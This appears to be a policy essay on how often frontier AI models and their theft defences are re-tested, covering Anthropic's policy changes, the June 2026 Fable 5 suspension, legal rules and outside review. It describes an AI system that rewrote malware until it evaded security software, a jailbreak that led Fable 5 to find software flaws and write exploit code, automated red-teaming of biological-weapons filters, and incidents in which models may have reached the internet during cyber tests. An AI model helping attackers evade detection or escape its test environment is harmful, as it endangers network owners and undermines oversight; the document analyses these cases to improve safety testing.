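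Attackers also improve, and AI now helps them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Report Exposes Severe AI Misuse As Top Safety Researchers Resign* (2026) describes an Anthropic threat report that said criminal and state-backed hackers were increasingly using AI. One group, resembling a known Russian one, was linked to an AI system that detected when security software had caught its malware and rewrote the code until the malware got through. A developer that tested its detection software against last year's malware would learn little about how well the software would work against that system.

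These cases involved Anthropic's less capable models. Mythos Preview, which completed the AI Security Institute's simulated takeover of an undefended company network, would probably give hackers much more help. By May 2026 the institute's hacking tasks were too easy to measure the limits of the best models, so nobody can say exactly how quickly a passed test goes out of date. But a red team from the previous year now probably represents a weaker attacker than the developer intended.

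A faster attacker can reverse a test result. Suppose a red team needs eight days to find Heron's weights and two more to copy them, and the staff notice on day four. The developer passes comfortably. If AI tools let the next team search five times as fast, it finds the weights in 1.6 days. Copying still takes two days, because a hardware limit sets the speed whatever the attacker's skill, so the team finishes after 3.6 days, before anyone notices. Defences that rely on attackers being slow or few therefore need retesting sooner than physical limits do.

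AI can also help developers repeat tests faster. Anthropic built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with people who had entered its competitions to defeat its biological-weapons filters. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 cases and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the competitions took weeks or months.

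Testing theft defences this way would be harder, because a failed attack on a filter produces only text, while a failed attack on a working network can interrupt a service or reach somebody else's computers. A developer could run the system against an isolated copy of its network, but the copy would lack the staff, suppliers and forgotten servers that a thief might exploit.

Requiring a full red-team exercise every three months would probably be a mistake. An exercise meant to imitate a patient criminal group may itself last several months, and the developer needs time for repairs. It would make more sense to check the main controls automatically all the time, run a full exercise at least once a year, and add another after a big change such as a new data centre. If a capability re-test shows that Heron has become much better at hacking, the developer should also test its defences again, on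 the assumption that thieves will soon have similar help.

### Secrecy and outside assurance

Publishing everything would help thieves. They could learn where to attack from a report that names an unrepaired weakness, and how fast they have to work from even an average detection time. Anthropic says it removed parts of its public roadmap partly to avoid revealing too much about its current protections.

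The risk of helping a thief justifies hiding the details of a security exercise, but not every result. A developer could state how many exercises it ran in a year, which class of attacker each team represented, which routes of attack it excluded, whether anybody reached the model weights, and what share of the serious findings it has repaired. Little of that would help a thief. But a company that had to admit its testers had succeeded might lose customers, and would have a reason to choose an easier exercise next time, so published results are useful only if someone outside the company can judge how hard the test was.

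An outside reviewer can check a company's claims without making the details public. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on material that Anthropic had not published, and still concluded in public that the company had not made its case. METR (2026) also received non-public evidence for its review of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic said in a 2026 risk report that it would show the removed passages to some outside reviewers and ask them whether it had been right to remove them. None of this tested theft defences, which would need reviewers with different skills, but the same arrangement could work. Anthropic already shows the complete roadmap to every full-time employee, so it would be hard to argue that one carefully chosen reviewer is too great a risk.

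Preparing for an outside review can itself uncover problems. Anthropic had found the three incidents it disclosed in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to review, it found a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

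Anthropic has faced little outside pressure so far. Its current policy requires a full outside review only if a report both covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out information that readers would need. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also ask for one, but thezvi notes that it did not for the August report. Customers and governments therefore mostly have to rely on the company's own account of how well it guards its weights.

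## What must follow a bad result, and who checks

The fourth premise in the argument for re-testing is that a developer can reduce the danger once it has detected a gain. Suppose Heron's testers report in month six that it has crossed the threshold for biological weapons. They tested a version without refusals or filters, so they know what Heron can do but not how much of it a customer can get. The developer should immediately ask the version on sale the same questions. It has some time to choose a response if the refusals and filters block the dangerous answers, but has to act that day if they don't.

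### Six possible responses

| Response | What it reduces | What it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger filters | Dangerous answers to ordinary customers | New jailbreaks, and more harmless requests blocked by mistake |
| Narrower access | Misuse by strangers | Misuse by approved customers, or through their accounts |
| Withdrawal | All use through the developer and its partners | The risk of theft, because the weights still exist |
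| Tighter security | Later thefts | Misuse by customers, and copies already stolen |
| A halt to training | The chance of building a stronger model before its safeguards are ready | The danger from the model already on sale |
| Deletion of the weights | Misuse and later theft | Copies already stolen |

Filters and access limits can be narrow. Heron's developer could block detailed questions about pathogens, or answer them only for laboratories it has vetted, and everyone else could still use Heron to write software. Withdrawing the model takes it away from everyone, but it is quick. A new filter may take weeks to train, and better security may take months.

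A halt to training is meant to prevent the building of Osprey, a stronger model, while the developer's security is still too weak to protect even Heron, but it does nothing about Heron itself.

### What Anthropic promised in 2025 and in 2026

Under the May 2025 policy, Anthropic had to apply the ASL-3 safeguards to any model it could not show to be far enough below a threshold. It also had to check that the model did not need a level above ASL-3. Until the ASL-3 safeguards were ready, the company had to use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, and it would choose the ones that changed least for customers. The last resort was to withdraw the model or delete its weights.

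Under a separate rule, Anthropic would not train any model with at least as much effective compute as the one that needed ASL-3 security until that security was in place. Training did not have to wait for the filters, since nobody outside the company can use a model that is still in training. The company also promised to rehearse pausing training and responding to a security incident involving the weights, and to notify the US government when a model needed more than the basic safeguards.

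A footnote to these rules included an exception. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its share of the added risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the government to act.

The July 2026 policy is much less definite about what Anthropic must do after a bad result. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against misuse of its models for known chemical and biological weapons, and to extend those protections to more kinds of use for models that could help develop new weapons. Beyond that, it must assess each danger in its Risk Reports and explain whether the benefits justify the risk, but the policy sets out no steps that end in withdrawing or deleting a model.

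| | May 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Response to a bad result | ASL-3 safeguards, or interim measures giving the same assurance | At least ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons; planned work and a published assessment for other dangers |
| If that is not enough | Withdraw the model or delete its weights | No fixed step |
| Training stronger models | Pause until ASL-3 security is in place | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
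| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead | The same two people, but the board and the Trust must approve if the case relies heavily on the risks that competitors pose anyway |

Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises a delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's own are worse.

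"Highly capable" here covers only models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or that dramatically speed up AI progress. A re-test that found a released model giving expert help with biological weapons would not trigger either promise. Anthropic also does not promise to delay if a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation it had in mind when it rewrote the policy.

The company can do more than it has promised. It says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases, and on 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced one. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the pause covers the general release of new advanced models and is meant to let safety and security keep up. This is more cautious than the delay rules require for most dangers. But the pause applies to new models,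 so it doesn't address capability gains in models that customers already have.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main argument for the 2026 change is that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

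When Anthropic announced the change, it also cited its ambiguous thresholds, slow government action, and safeguards that no single company could put in place alone. It could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the blog thezvi, credits the company with announcing the change openly and in advance. It objects that people had relied on the old promises, and that breaking them makes it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another's commitments later. A second post describes the new policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can rewrite it at any time and decides for itself what counts as a strong argument. The complaint is a little weaker because Anthropic had warned, in the footnote in the 2025 policy, that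 it might lower its requirements if a competitor ignored the danger. Still, the new policy mostly lets Anthropic continue unless something specific happens, whereas the old one required it to stop by default.

Nathan Calvin, another critic, listed the loss of unilateral promises to slow down or stop among his complaints. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei replied by listing costly safety measures the company had taken, including strict biology filters and a delay to Mythos. These measures are real evidence of how the company behaves, but they don't help an outsider predict what it will do after the next bad result, which is the purpose of a commitment.

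The argument about competitors is strongest when applied to a halt in training, because a company that stops can lose its place at the frontier. It is much weaker for the old rules on released models. Tightening a filter does not put a competitor ahead, and Anthropic says it put the ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost. It could have dropped the promise to pause training and kept the promise to withdraw a model it could not make safe.

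### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic, a leading developer, withdrew a released model on the government's orders. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model as Fable 5, with fewer safeguards.

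Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

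The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any export or transfer of the models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), which calls the extension of export controls to AI models and access to them unprecedented. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who is in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to.

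The two sides gave different reasons for the order. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no specific details and the company understood the concern to be a narrow jailbreak. The two explanations are compatible, because a foreign service would need some way around the filters to misuse Fable. But the remedies differ, because a better filter deals with the jailbreak, while the risk of foreign military use is also a reason to check who the customers are.

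Anthropic tested whether the jailbreak had exposed anything new. Weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit. If these results are right, taking Fable offline did little to stop anyone from doing what the Amazon researchers had done. But the results cover only one technique, and they come from Anthropic, which wanted Fable back online. A government that saw a safeguard fail within three days of release might reasonably have worried that other jailbreaks would work too.

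Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, but it also stops more harmless coding work than before. Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

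The company also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks quickly. DW reported that Lutnick's letter lifting the controls mentioned commitments by Anthropic, including one to look for security risks and deal with them. The controls ended on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable was back on sale the next day. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June.

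Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would measure how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first measure. An agreed scale would have made the two sides' dispute in June more precise.

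The episode supports the fourth premise in one respect, because Anthropic took only hours to cut off a model used around the world and had a targeted repair ready in under three weeks. It could do so because the weights were on machines that it or its partners ran. The episode is weaker evidence for re-testing, because an outside report prompted the order, no scheduled test was involved, and the problem was a hole in the safeguards, not a gain in what the model could do.

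Export law was also an awkward tool for this purpose because it controls which people and countries may have something. By its terms, it left Americans free to use a model the government considered too dangerous for others. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a fair and transparent process set out in statute. It warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to Lutnick, Rep. Liccardo's office also questioned what the order meant for other developers.

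### Whether a re-test has changed a model's safeguards

The clearest proof that re-testing works would be a scheduled test that by itself led a developer to strengthen a released model's safeguards. The changes that developers have explained in most detail had other causes. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 at release, and OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent its "High" rating at launch. The Amazon report prompted the change for Fable 5.

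Even a long run of re-tests with no change in safeguards would hardly help an outsider judge whether the tests are any good. Suppose a developer re-tests a model ten times, with a 5% chance each time that the model has crossed a threshold since the last test. If the tests catch every crossing, the chance that all ten rounds end without a change is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If they miss half of the crossings, it is 0.975¹⁰, or about 78%. Good and poor tests would therefore both probably produce ten rounds without a change.

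Silence may have other innocent explanations. A developer may replace a model before anyone improves it enough to matter, or strengthen the safeguards early because it expects a bad result. It may also strengthen them after a re-test without saying why. To rule these explanations out, the developer would have to publish dated results for the same model, including the uneventful ones.

### What the law requires

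A company can rewrite its own policy, so it matters how much of this the law requires regardless. Anthropic says that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the EU's AI Act oblige frontier developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. A duty to publish a framework doesn't itself require a company to re-test every three months, but it lets the public see what interval the company has chosen and gives a regulator a text to hold it to.

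The European rules come closest to requiring re-tests. The AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their providers must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Companies may sign the code of practice to show that they are meeting these duties. Those that sign commit to setting trigger points for further evaluations and to defining a security goal, including which attackers they mean to stop.

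The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for these models since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neglecting an evaluation could therefore cost a company far more than breaking a promise. But a company that chooses its own triggers can choose undemanding ones, so much depends on how strictly the Commission judges them.

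New York's state law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028.

Anthropic sets out its legal commitments in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and says it will use separate documents wherever the law requires more than its own policy covers. A regulator may therefore be checking a different document from the policy that people quote. Calvin objects that the framework has no binding provisions on models Anthropic uses only internally. That would be a serious gap in protection against theft, since a strong unreleased model would be at least as useful to a thief as a released one.

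### Who checks

Staff are the people best placed to notice a skipped or careless test. Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, employees can report a suspected breach anonymously and choose a recipient other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect the employee from retaliation, and to update the board every quarter. It also promises not to use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

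This system can enforce only what the policy requires. In 2024 an employee could have reported that a three-month test was late. Today the policy sets no date for re-testing an old model, so an employee who thought Heron needed a new test could raise a disagreement but would have no breach to report. Anthropic does ask for internal criticism of each draft Risk Report, including its methods, and shows the complete version to at least 200 employees.

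The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive each report once the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Both bodies rely largely on what those two officers and their staff tell them, though the Trust can ask for an outside review.

Roughly once a year, Anthropic also hires an outside firm to check whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. By the policy's own terms, this review covers compliance with procedure and not "substantive outcomes". The difference is easy to see if one imagines the same reviewer looking at Heron's latest round:

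| Whether a test took place | Whether it was good |
| --- | --- |
| Did the developer publish its report on time? | Were the results recent enough to reflect current tools? |
| Does the report give results for every model? | Did the testers try as hard as a capable attacker would? |
| Did the right people approve it? | Did the evidence justify their decision? |
| Does it describe the safeguards? | Would they stop a skilled attacker? |

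An auditing firm can answer the questions on the left from dated documents. The questions on the right need people who know how to elicit a model's abilities and have access to the model, or at least to the raw results. A developer could pass every procedural review for years even if its tests were too weak to find anything.

Companies also check themselves. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met a goal in October 2026, almost three months early, with an automated red-teaming system that outperformed its outside jailbreak hunters. Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and decided the goal had been met. The result may well be right, but outsiders have to rely on the company's own account.

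METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is a better example of a check on substance. Its researchers spent about 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed staff to find out how fast the company's models were improving. They also read the private version of the August Risk Report. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, they concluded that the public version understated how much progress was speeding up. A procedural review would not have found this, because Anthropic had published the report on time and in the required form.

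The same case shows how much a reviewer depends on the company it reviews. Anthropic invited METR and decided which of its findings to withhold, which limited what METR could say about the size of the speed-up. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the cuts protected commercial secrets and avoided giving a guide to others who want to go faster. METR takes no payment for such work, but AI companies give it access to their models, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them.

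In September 2026 Amodei promised to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic on a continuing basis, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), described METR's review as separate from that promise. Evaluators inside a company could watch a re-test and object to weak elicitation before anyone relies on the score. To be useful to the public, they would also need the right to publish their objections and some protection against the company ending the arrangement over them.

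Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on "super intelligence" with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that ignored its auditor would risk embarrassment and perhaps the government's displeasure.

Anthropic's own policy has a stronger check, but only for highly capable models. If a Risk Report covers such a model and the public version leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete copy. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them. Anthropic asks them to review the quality of its evidence, reasoning and redactions and to publish their view within 30 days. They may criticise the company publicly as long as they keep its confidential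 information secret.

But the policy makes the outside review compulsory only once Anthropic itself decides that the model is highly capable. One way a model can qualify is if AI progress is running at twice its earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and is likely to accelerate further. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR's central estimate was about double, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold, but the range is wide enough that a careful person could also conclude it had not.
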